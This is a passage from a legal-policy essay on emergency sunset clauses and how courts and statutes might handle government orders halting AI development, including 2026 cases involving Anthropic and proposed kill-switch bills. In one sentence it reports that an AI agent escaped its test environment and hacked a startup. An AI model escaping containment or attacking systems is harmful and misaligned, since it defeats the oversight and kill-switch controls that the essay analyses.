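3. The relief suited the emergency and came with conditions.
4. The conditions were reasonable, since interest kept running and the lender received the rental value while it waited.
5. The law was temporary, and "could not validly outlast the emergency".

The end date made the Court more tolerant of Minnesota's law because it turned the loss of a contract right into a delay. But the payments of $40 a month probably mattered as much. Without them, the lender would have received nothing for two years, and Hughes plainly cared about that. He also relied on *Chastleton* for the point that courts may always ask whether the emergency continues, so the Court upheld the law on the understanding that a judge could end it early.

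Justice George Sutherland, dissenting, predicted "gradual but ever-advancing encroachments" on contracts. Events in New York soon provided some evidence for this. In 1933 the state suspended foreclosures for unpaid principal on mortgages made before July 1932. Borrowers still had to pay interest, taxes and insurance. The suspension was for one year, but the legislature kept extending it, by two years in 1941 and by one year every other time. In 1944 a savings bank tried to foreclose on a mortgage whose principal had fallen due in 1924. By then the Depression was over, and the bank pointed to higher payrolls, fuller bank accounts and rising property values.

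In *East New York Savings Bank v. Hahn* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the bank without dissent, holding that the legislature, not a court, should weigh such evidence. Justice Felix Frankfurter praised New York's handling of the renewals as lawmaking "at its fairest". Joint committees had studied the mortgage market and reported before the legislature voted. As conditions improved, the state had made borrowers start to repay principal, at 2% a year under the 1944 law and 3% under the 1945 one.

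*Hahn* is hard to reconcile with the idea that these laws were acceptable because they had an end date. When the Court ruled, a one-year measure had lasted twelve years, and the emergency that had justified it was over. Frankfurter answered that the reasons for a law may change. The legislature's advisers had warned that after more than eight years of blocked foreclosures, ending the moratorium suddenly might cause a worse emergency than the original one. The moratorium's length had thus become a reason to continue it. That argument is sensible for mortgages, but a government could use it to defend almost any long restriction. In New York's favour, the rising repayments show that the state was winding the measure down.

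Frankfurter dismissed *Chastleton* in two sentences, saying that the differences were "too glaring to require exposition". He should have explained them. Perhaps he meant that New York had investigated before each of its later renewals, whereas Holmes had thought Congress's declaration might be untrue. The Court had also largely stopped second-guessing economic laws in the late 1930s, so the justices had little reason to care whether a mortgage law was temporary.

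### Where a date helps in court

An expiry date can help only a measure that courts would strike down if it were permanent. A limit of 50 people in a banquet hall would probably survive rational basis review even without an end date, so adding one does not help the state. Similarly, California's supreme court held in *Birkenfeld v. City of Berkeley* (1976) that a city no longer needs an emergency to justify rent control.

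Under strict scrutiny, an expiry date helps a little, since a shorter ban is a narrower one. But the state still has to explain why it needs the ban for the remaining weeks.

An expiry date helps a measure most under tests that weigh its burdens against its benefits, because a delay is a smaller burden than a permanent loss. *Blaisdell* fits this pattern, and so does the Texas ruling on abortion, in which the judges treated a ban of a few weeks as a postponement. The reasoning in both cases is weaker if the state keeps renewing the measure or the person affected can't wait, because the burden is then more than a delay.

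Courts still use the old cases. In 2020 a federal judge hearing a challenge to Massachusetts's pandemic eviction moratorium, *Baptiste v. Kennealy*, quoted *Chastleton* on laws that lapse when their emergencies end, and also cited *Hahn*. Together, the two older cases suggest that a court will tolerate renewals if the legislature has re-examined the facts and adjusted the measure, but will be more suspicious if the legislature has merely repeated that the emergency continues.

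### Renewal by notice

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 is the standard example of an expiry date that doesn't bind. Congress passed it because old emergencies had accumulated. A Senate committee found four still in effect in 1973, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. President Roosevelt had declared one over the banks in 1933, President Truman one over the Korean War in 1950, and President Nixon two more, over a postal strike and the balance of payments.

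Under the Act, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, which requires no vote. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and presidents of both parties renewed it for more than four decades. Most long-lived emergencies support economic sanctions, which presidents want to keep for foreign policy reasons that have little to do with urgency.

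The National Emergencies Act originally let the two houses of Congress end an emergency by a joint vote that the president couldn't veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court held, in a case about deportation, that Congress can't take binding action of this kind without presenting it to the president. Congress then amended the Act, so a resolution ending an emergency now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions and the emergency continued. A resolution did end the COVID-19 emergency that he declared in March 2020, but only because President Biden signed it in April 2023.

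Gersen recounts that when the First Congress debated whether a tax on imports should have an end date, some members thought it unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry answered that without an end date, the president or a single house could block the repeal. A president who can renew an emergency alone can likewise keep it from ending, even though it has an end date.

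Requiring a legislative vote doesn't always prevent repeated renewals. According to an article published by Temple University, France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, at first for twelve days, and renewals kept it going until 2017. The French parliament voted for those renewals and then wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. Legislators could have let the emergency lapse, but few politicians want to be the one who ended it just before another attack.

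### Day limits after 2020

Many American states moved in the opposite direction after the pandemic. The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023) counted 1,531 bills on officials' emergency health powers between January 2021 and May 2022. States enacted 191 of them, though some expanded those powers.

The new time limits are short. In Kentucky, emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the legislature renews them. Pennsylvania cut its limit from 90 days to 21, and only the legislature can extend it. In Florida, which went furthest, emergency health orders end after seven days unless local officials vote to extend them, according to Scientific American, and the legislature can also cancel orders itself.

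Michelle Mello and her colleagues think reforms of this sort leave people less safe. Their *States Adopt Dangerous Legal Reforms Undercutting Public Health Emergency Powers* (Stanford Health Policy, 2024) argues that the pandemic exposed gaps in emergency law and that many states responded by making them worse. Mello wrote in the *BMJ*, as Stanford Law School reports, that political forces had pushed reform "strongly in one direction". Lawrence Gostin, another professor of public health law, told the public radio station WHCP (2026) that the country is now "in a much weaker position" to handle a health emergency. By then, more than half the states had changed their public health powers.

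The objection is strongest against very short limits. A person infected with the coronavirus may take up to two weeks to fall ill, and longer to reach a hospital. Under a seven-day limit, local officials would have to vote on extending a closure before anyone could tell if it was working. A 21-day limit is more reasonable in that respect, but the legislature still has to be able to meet and agree on each extension during an outbreak.

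But Mello's criticism covers much more than expiry dates. Kansas, for example, barred health boards from issuing many kinds of orders without the approval of local politicians, and limited contact tracing. Under rules like these, an official may lack a power on the first day of an outbreak, whereas an expiry date lets the official use it for 30 days before asking for more. A state could reject the Kansas rules and keep Kentucky's. The claim that the limits will lead to more deaths is also still a prediction. LawAtlas (2022), which argued for strong emergency powers in a policy brief, conceded that it was too early for firm conclusions about how to divide those powers among the branches of government.

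Short limits do help public health officials in one way. Challengers in Michigan and Wisconsin attacked orders for lack of authority, and that argument is much harder to make after a recent vote to renew the emergency.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed making each renewal of emergency powers harder to win than the last, to keep renewal from becoming a habit. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and doubted that judges would restrain a president during a panic, so he wanted the legislature to do it.

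The president could act alone for a week or two while Congress assembled. After that, the emergency would need votes on this schedule:

| Period | Share of votes needed | House of 435 | Senate of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two months | A majority | 218 | 51 |
| Next two months | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| Next two months | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 348 | 80 |

After about six months, slightly more than a fifth of either house could end the emergency. Governments would have to win over their opponents or let the emergency end. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which a simple majority of the National Assembly can extend an emergency once, but every later extension needs 60%.

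Ackerman's scheme suits a terrorist attack, after which the danger usually recedes and the government mainly has to prevent a second strike. It would work badly in a pandemic. If the clock had started in March 2020, the 80% rule would have applied before the autumn surge, and slightly more than a fifth of either house could then have ended every emergency measure, however good the evidence for it. The rising threshold has the same flaw as the duration argument, because it treats elapsed time as a measure of the remaining danger. A constant majority threshold, with a fresh vote every two months, would avoid that flaw but would also let a disciplined majority party renew an emergency indefinitely.

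### What a deadline does to lawmakers

Gersen proposes a presumption in favour of temporary laws for newly recognized risks, whether or not the danger is expected to fade. He argues that lawmakers facing a new risk are likely to make mistakes, because they know little and because frightened voters tend to overestimate dangers that are fresh in their minds. An end date forces lawmakers to decide again when they know more and the panic has eased. It also gives lobbyists a reason to be honest, since they will need the same legislators' votes at renewal. Gersen compares this approach to venture capital, where investors release money in stages and can stop if the company disappoints.

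He also calculates how an end date changes a law's value. Suppose a law is worth v a year to some group, which values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the year before. A permanent law that is never repealed is worth v/(1 − δ) to the group. If v is $10 million and δ is 0.9, that is $100 million, whereas the same law for three years with no renewal is worth $10 million + $9 million + $8.1 million, or $27.1 million. Both those who would gain from the temporary law and those who would lose should therefore fight less hard over it. Opponents can also save their effort for the deadline, because blocking a renewal is easier than winning a repeal.

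This helps a government act quickly in a crisis, but a serious objection is that a law that could not pass as a permanent measure may pass because it looks temporary, and then stay. Gersen admits that legislators may examine a temporary bill less carefully, in which case the review at expiry has to make up for a worse first one. If the original decision was right, the deadline only gives opponents a chance to undo it. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, is more sceptical, and argues that sunset clauses don't usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

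The federal tax cuts of 2017 show how this can happen. Underhill and Ayres report that Congress set many of them to expire at the end of 2025, which reduced their official ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Critics said at the time that a later Congress would probably keep them. In July 2025 Congress made most of the individual cuts permanent.

Underhill and Ayres also tested whether sunsets increase public support for a law. In autumn 2019 they asked 1,639 American adults to judge a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with public insurance. The law had no end date, a fixed end date, or a provision that made its continuation depend on an evaluation, and its wording leaned liberal, conservative or neutral. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to back conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to back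 liberal ones. The result may not carry over to legislators in an emergency, since the participants were members of the public reading about ordinary health policy. It still counts against the common assumption that an end date makes any measure easier to pass.

The other main objection to expiry dates is that renewal becomes a habit, and the evidence suggests that this depends on how much work renewal takes. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarizes a 2025 study of American states that he wrote with a co-author. They found that sunsets on agencies were associated with the most consistent economic gains, and that sunsets work best when lapse is a credible threat and someone has to actively choose to renew. New York's committees and a president's annual notice differ in roughly this way.

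Some laws with sunset clauses do expire on schedule. Congress banned certain assault weapons in 1994 for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent. Congress renewed most of the expiring PATRIOT Act powers in March 2006, after an intense debate and a three-month extension. These federal laws each had a fixed end date and needed a vote in Congress to continue. Their outcomes differed because of who had the votes when the date arrived, and the drafters of a statute can't settle that in advance.

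## How courts might treat an order halting AI development

An AI halt order would require developers to stop training, running or releasing specified AI systems. Halting a system already in use would take a working product away from people who depend on it, unlike halting the training of a new one. The order would most likely come from the president or the Commerce Department, because the big developers sell across the country and abroad and the government's concerns are mostly about national security. A governor could also try to issue one under a state emergency statute, but it could only stop work inside that state.

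In July 2026, two House members introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked a startup, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Unless Congress passes such a law, officials have to rely on statutes written for other purposes.

| Existing federal power | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls (Export Control Reform Act, 2018) | Sending controlled technology abroad, or releasing it to foreign nationals | Use by Americans, and perhaps all use over the internet |
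| Sanctions (International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977) | Transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest | Purely domestic work, and "informational materials" |
| Supply-chain exclusion (two procurement statutes) | What the government and its contractors buy | Every other customer |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Making companies supply what national defence needs | Orders to stop supplying |

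None of these clearly covers an American company that trains a model with American staff for American customers.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In the nearest real case, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national from its two most powerful systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

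The two sides disagreed about why this was necessary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's complaint about the company's "recklessness". Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

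Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, confidentially and at once, that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One is a regulation about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China. It fits badly because the letter covered foreigners from every country and didn't name any such use. The other at least covers the right subject, since it lets an agency set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

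The bigger difficulty is whether someone who types a question into a model and gets an answer has received an export. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, never leave Anthropic's servers. Commerce has said that merely potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government's best reply is that users can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But Commerce's rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

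Rozenshtein also suggests that a dangerous answer from a model might itself be an export, because export rules cover information needed to develop controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That would support a control on dangerous answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the point in dispute. He notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters doubted the existing law went that far. He still calls the legal framework "facially plausible", whereas the Harvard essay calls the order's backing "novel and uncertain". The essay has the better argument about ordinary users. Commerce would have had a much stronger legal case if it had controlled only the weights.

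Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). A week later Commerce lifted the controls after a review (Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)), and the models returned on 1 July. The order had lasted eighteen days, barely enough time for a judge to read the briefs, so a short halt may escape review whether or not it is lawful.

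### Two courts and the Pentagon's blacklist

Judges have said more about a different federal action against Anthropic. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February and early March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

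Anthropic won on nearly everything in San Francisco. Judge Rita Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security in her ruling of 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, and its main fear was that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's undisputed technical evidence showed that the company has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Officials also hadn't acted as if they feared such interference. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, and just afterwards a senior official told the company that a deal was "very close".

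Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on the other statute, by 2–1, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the designation reasonable and wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority considered it the Secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree.

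Both courts kept to their early positions. The Washington judges refused to suspend the designation in April, when it was about a month old, and upheld it in September. Judge Lin had already provisionally blocked the government's measures in the spring. Which court heard the case evidently mattered more than when it ruled. Politics may also have mattered, since Trump appointed both judges in the Washington majority and President Biden appointed Lin, but a Republican president also appointed the Washington dissenter, Karen Henderson.

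These rulings are an imperfect guide to a halt order, because they are partly about what the military buys. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own supplier. A government that forbids a company to sell to anyone is doing more than choosing what to buy, so the Washington majority's reasoning should carry less weight in a case about a halt order.

### What a developer could argue

| Claim | What the judge would ask | Deference to officials |
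|---|---|---|
| No statutory authority | Does any statute allow this order? | Little, since judges interpret statutes themselves |
| Due process | Did the developer get notice and a chance to respond? If not, was there real urgency? | Some, on urgency |
| Free speech | Does the order restrict expression, or punish criticism? | Depends heavily on the answer |
| Arbitrary agency action | Did the agency look at the evidence and explain itself? | A good deal, if there is a proper record |

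The claim about authority looks strongest on paper but could be hard to win. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. But people who challenge agencies normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from that kind of review. A developer would then have to show that officials had plainly exceeded their powers, a claim that the Supreme Court said in 2025 rarely succeeds. Lin rejected such a claim from Anthropic even as she ruled for the company under the Administrative Procedure Act. So a court might have left the June order in place even if it thought Commerce had probably misread its own rules.

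The exemption also affects claims that an agency acted arbitrarily. Judges deciding such a claim ask only whether the agency considered the evidence and gave a sensible explanation, not whether it made the best decision. If Commerce had acted under a statute without the exemption, the June order would have been vulnerable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes Commerce for acting without a formal testing process or any agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. Under such a statute, a judge could have asked Commerce for both.

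Due process would give a developer a hearing, but the developer wouldn't necessarily get its model back. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a firm that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, an agency that can't show a particular need for speed must tell the company what it plans to do, share its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply. Real urgency can excuse an agency from these steps. The classic example is a suspected terrorist group that would move its money if officials warned it.

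A hearing in the Pentagon dispute would have let Anthropic explain that it had no way to switch off an installed model. Time also matters to this claim. A government that has just discovered a dangerous capability may have to act the same evening, but that urgency can't explain why the developer still hasn't had a hearing three months later.

Speech claims are harder to predict. A developer could argue that a model's code or answers are expression, a question courts have not settled. If a judge agreed and treated a halt on release as a ban on publishing, the government would face one of the heaviest burdens in American law, which it failed to meet in 1971 when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. If the judge thought the order was aimed at what a model can do and affected expression only incidentally, the government would face intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding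 test, and might well win. A halt on training would be the easiest to defend against a speech claim, since a training run doesn't communicate anything.

A developer could also claim that officials were retaliating against it for criticizing them. Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic, citing Hegseth's complaint about its "master class in arrogance". The Washington majority instead attributed the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The June order would have been open to the same claim of retaliation. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Retaliation would be much harder to prove if an order covered every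 developer above some technical threshold.

### Why the worship cases and *Jacobson* don't carry over

In June 2026 the government restricted Fable but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said both could find the same flaws. A church treated this way would have had an excellent case under *Tandon v. Newsom*, but that decision's equal-treatment rule protects religious exercise, which a software company isn't engaged in. The company's complaint about a favoured competitor would get rational basis review, under which the owners of closed gyms and restaurants nearly always lost. The better treatment of GPT-5.5 would still be useful evidence that officials acted arbitrarily or had a grudge.

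*Jacobson v. Massachusetts* would give the federal government little support, because the case concerned a state's police power, which the federal government lacks. Congress could surely regulate AI companies as part of interstate commerce, but a federal official would still need a statute to order a halt. Under *Jacobson*, judges defer on whether a health measure is wise, but a developer's best argument would be that Congress never authorized the order. A governor could rely on *Jacobson* more easily, though a state that tried to stop a nationwide service would run into limits on state control of interstate commerce.

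If Congress did pass a clear statute, the government would hardly miss *Jacobson*, because rational basis review is about as lenient.

### The emergency tariff ruling

President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 2025 to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. The Act lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" the importation of foreign property. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this power doesn't include tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the power to tax belongs to Congress and that no earlier president had read the Act this way in its half-century. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the rule from the 2021 eviction decision that Congress must clearly authorize such major powers. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

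A halt order is less vulnerable to this reasoning than a tariff was. The tariff failed because the Act doesn't mention tariffs or taxes. The Act does mention preventing and prohibiting transactions, so a president who forbade an American company to sell model access to customers in China would be using a power the statute names. The sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes.

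An order under the Act would be harder to defend if it applied to Americans. The Act covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and a training run in Texas for customers in Ohio doesn't obviously involve any such property. Government lawyers could point to foreign shareholders, but then the Act would cover nearly every large company in the country, and judges who refused to read "regulate" as authorizing tariffs would probably reject such a broad interpretation. Congress has also barred presidents from using the Act to control "informational materials", and a developer would argue that a model's answers qualify.

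The tariff case suggests that declaring an emergency doesn't extend an old statute to cover something new. That weakens the legal case for a broad domestic halt even on its first day, because the ruling didn't depend on how long the tariffs had lasted.

### Would deference shrink during a halt?

The duration argument depends on officials learning more as the months pass. During the pandemic, the virus kept circulating, so scientists kept learning about it whatever the governors did. How much anyone learns about AI during a halt would depend on which activities the order stops.

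If the government stops public access but lets the developer and outside testers keep examining the model, uncertainty may fall quickly. In June, Commerce took eighteen days to satisfy itself about two models. If the government stops training, nobody can test the system it is worried about, because that system hasn't been built. Researchers can study smaller models and guess how a larger one would behave, but their guesses may be no better after a year. An order could even slow their research. Rozenshtein points out that strict controls on model weights would keep Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the problems the government wanted them to fix. A developer could fairly argue that courts shouldn't give officials extra deference because of uncertainty that the officials' own order prolongs.

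The lack of visible harm is also hard to interpret. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model in public use has a 20 percent chance of causing an obvious disaster within six months. If the model runs for six months without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 44 percent (0.4 ÷ 0.9). If the government has halted the model, there would be no disaster whether or not it was dangerous, so the figure stays at 50 percent. The developer will say the fear was exaggerated and the government will say the halt worked, but the lack of a disaster during the halt is not evidence for either claim.

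A judge could look elsewhere, such as at similar models still running in other countries. That comparison has the same weakness as comparing one state's church closures with another's, because the things compared may be less alike than they look. A record from before the halt also helps. The New York churches relied on months of services without an outbreak, and Lin gave weight to the two years in which the government had used, tested and praised Claude. A new model has no such record and could not build one during a halt.

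The premise about growing burdens fits AI better than it fitted most pandemic orders. A closed banquet hall loses roughly the same amount each week. A halted developer loses customers to competitors who are still improving their products, and may not get them back. The benefit of the halt shrinks at the same time, because once several other companies offer the same capability, keeping one model offline prevents very little. Both effects are strongest when an order covers a single company and much weaker when it covers everyone, which is a reason for a judge to be more suspicious of a narrow halt than a broad one. (A national halt still leaves foreign rivals free to continue.)

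Judges may not give the burden much weight, though. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 from the Pentagon's measures, and in April the appeals court still called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Courts deciding whether to block an order early in a case also tend to give less weight to financial losses than to people missing a Sunday service.

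Congress also gets time to act during a long halt, but as in the pandemic, that bears only on who should decide.

### How patient judges would be

Judges might well tolerate a halt at first, because they would know little about the model, the government would be predicting a catastrophe, and a wrong decision to release it might be impossible to undo. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, saying the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and asking whether the company had made a "strong showing" that it would win. A developer that can't make that showing within a few weeks remains bound by the order while the case continues. This early tolerance would come largely from the rules for emergency relief, not from how recent the emergency is.

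Courts could also defer for years on national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a statute that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Officials had been warning about the app since at least 2020, and the justices still gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about what China might do with Americans' data. A judge may never feel able to say that the danger from a foreign rival or a dangerous capability has passed, because some of the evidence will be secret and there is no equivalent of a pandemic's case counts, which eventually fall. But Congress had passed a law aimed specifically at TikTok, so the case is little guide to how courts would treat an official who stretches an export regulation.

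Without such a law, courts might not defer even in the first week. Just Security argues that if the administration tried to impose mandatory permits for AI models without plausible statutory backing, its attempt "would be immediately frustrated by the courts". A 1952 case offers some support for this view. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks because no statute allowed it.

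"Immediately" is probably too optimistic, however. A trade court ruled against the emergency tariffs in May 2025, but importers kept paying them during the appeals, until the Supreme Court ruled almost nine months later. A developer could lose its lead during a nine-month halt, and winning the case wouldn't restore it.

I would put the most weight on the statute.

Judges would probably defer for a long time to a halt that Congress has clearly authorized. Without that authorization, the government's best hope is that the order ends before anyone can rule on it. Officials can also avoid judges by asking a developer to delay a release, which leaves the developer with no order to challenge in court. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's framework for reviewing new models is "voluntary" in name only.

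## Writing an AI halt power that expires

Congress could clearly authorize AI halt orders, which the export and sanctions laws do not do. By early December 2026, its members had published several bills that would do so, but none had become law. The bills differ a good deal on how long a halt could last and who could extend it.

### The bills of 2026

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has the most detailed time limits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). To do so, the Secretary would have to find an imminent risk that the model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property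 damage, in a single incident.

A provisional order would rest on a preliminary determination and expire after 45 days. A final order would need a full written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal trial court in Washington. If each order began when the last one expired, the Secretary would have to make a full finding on day 45 and new ones on days 135, 225 and 315.

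The summary sets no limit on renewals. Congress would receive a copy of every order and a report twice a year, but it would not vote. The official who issued an order could therefore keep renewing it, as governors often could in the pandemic, but would have to prove the case again each time, which governors seldom had to do.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and the time limits may have changed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place. The July version would have overridden some of those laws.

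They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current bills. Its discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Secretary of Commerce block the release of a dangerous model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The government could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. In the meantime, officials could halt a model before the bill's evaluators were in place to gather the evidence for renewing the order.

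In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise due process and "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Neither that announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues gives a time limit for emergency orders.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Government inaction could therefore keep a model off the market indefinitely, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it eventually frees the developer.

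The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Because the ban would be permanent, the bill does not have to settle when it would expire.

July's AI Kill Switch Act would instead let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure.

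### How long the first order should last

The Commerce Department took eighteen days in June 2026 to resolve its concerns about two models already in use, so thirty days looks like enough for a model that officials can examine, if the developer cooperates. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days would allow more time for testing and for a judge to rule before the order ends. But a developer loses customers from the first day of a halt, and officials who have 45 days will be tempted to take the full 45.

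A drafter could reasonably allow 30 days for a halt on use and longer for a halt on training. A training run takes many months, so pausing it for one month does relatively little harm, and officials would learn little about the unfinished system in that time.

Short orders also tend to escape review, because federal courts normally dismiss a challenge to an order once it has expired. They make an exception for brief disputes that are likely to recur between the same parties, but a developer can't rely on it. Congress could let developers claim compensation for an unlawful halt, since courts can still decide a claim for money after the order ends. That would make officials more careful about ordering halts, perhaps too careful in a real emergency.

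### Who may renew it

The executive branch has the model testers and the classified intelligence, and it can renew a halt order in an afternoon. That ease is also the problem, because renewal can become routine, as the yearly notices continuing emergencies under the National Emergencies Act show. Congress would have to debate a renewal in public, and its approval would settle most arguments about legal authority, but its members may let an order lapse for reasons unrelated to the model.

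A 2025 Senate bill offers a rough model for requiring congressional approval. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would require a joint resolution of Congress to change the definition of covered systems. Drafters could also require a joint resolution to extend a halt.

A rule that an order lapses unless Congress approves it also prevents a president from keeping the order in force by veto, as the president did with the border emergency in 2019. A president who wants a halt to continue will sign the extension.

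A vote to extend a halt on one named company could also conflict with the Constitution, which forbids Congress to punish a particular person or firm by statute without a trial. TikTok argued that the law threatening to ban it broke this rule, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in December 2024 because the law was not a punishment. Congress would still be safer extending a halt that covers every model with a specified dangerous ability.

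### What each renewal must contain

Unless the statute defines "fresh finding," officials could meet the requirement with reworded declarations like those that failed in Wisconsin. A stricter statute would require them to report what they have tested since the last order, what the developer said in reply, and why a narrower restriction would not work.

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) partly does this. It requires an order to describe the source of the danger, the criteria for lifting the order, and any repair that would remove the risk. An order could also cover only certain users, purposes or channels of access, so the Secretary would have trouble arguing that a total halt was the only option.

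The weak point is the technical assessment, which the Secretary must prepare only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding". This gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any, because without published methods no assessment is required. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

Officials may also struggle to get the evidence. The Canary Institute post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July bill gave the government no subpoena power. Licensed outside assessors would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only about five companies were big enough to need an assessor. For a smaller developer, the Secretary would carry the burden of proof while relying mostly on what the developer chose to reveal. The bill also did not require the Secretary to act on a report.

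The word "imminent" makes a halt harder to defend over time. Six months in, a developer could argue that a model nobody is running can't present an imminent risk. The statute should define imminent risk by what would happen if the halt ended tomorrow.

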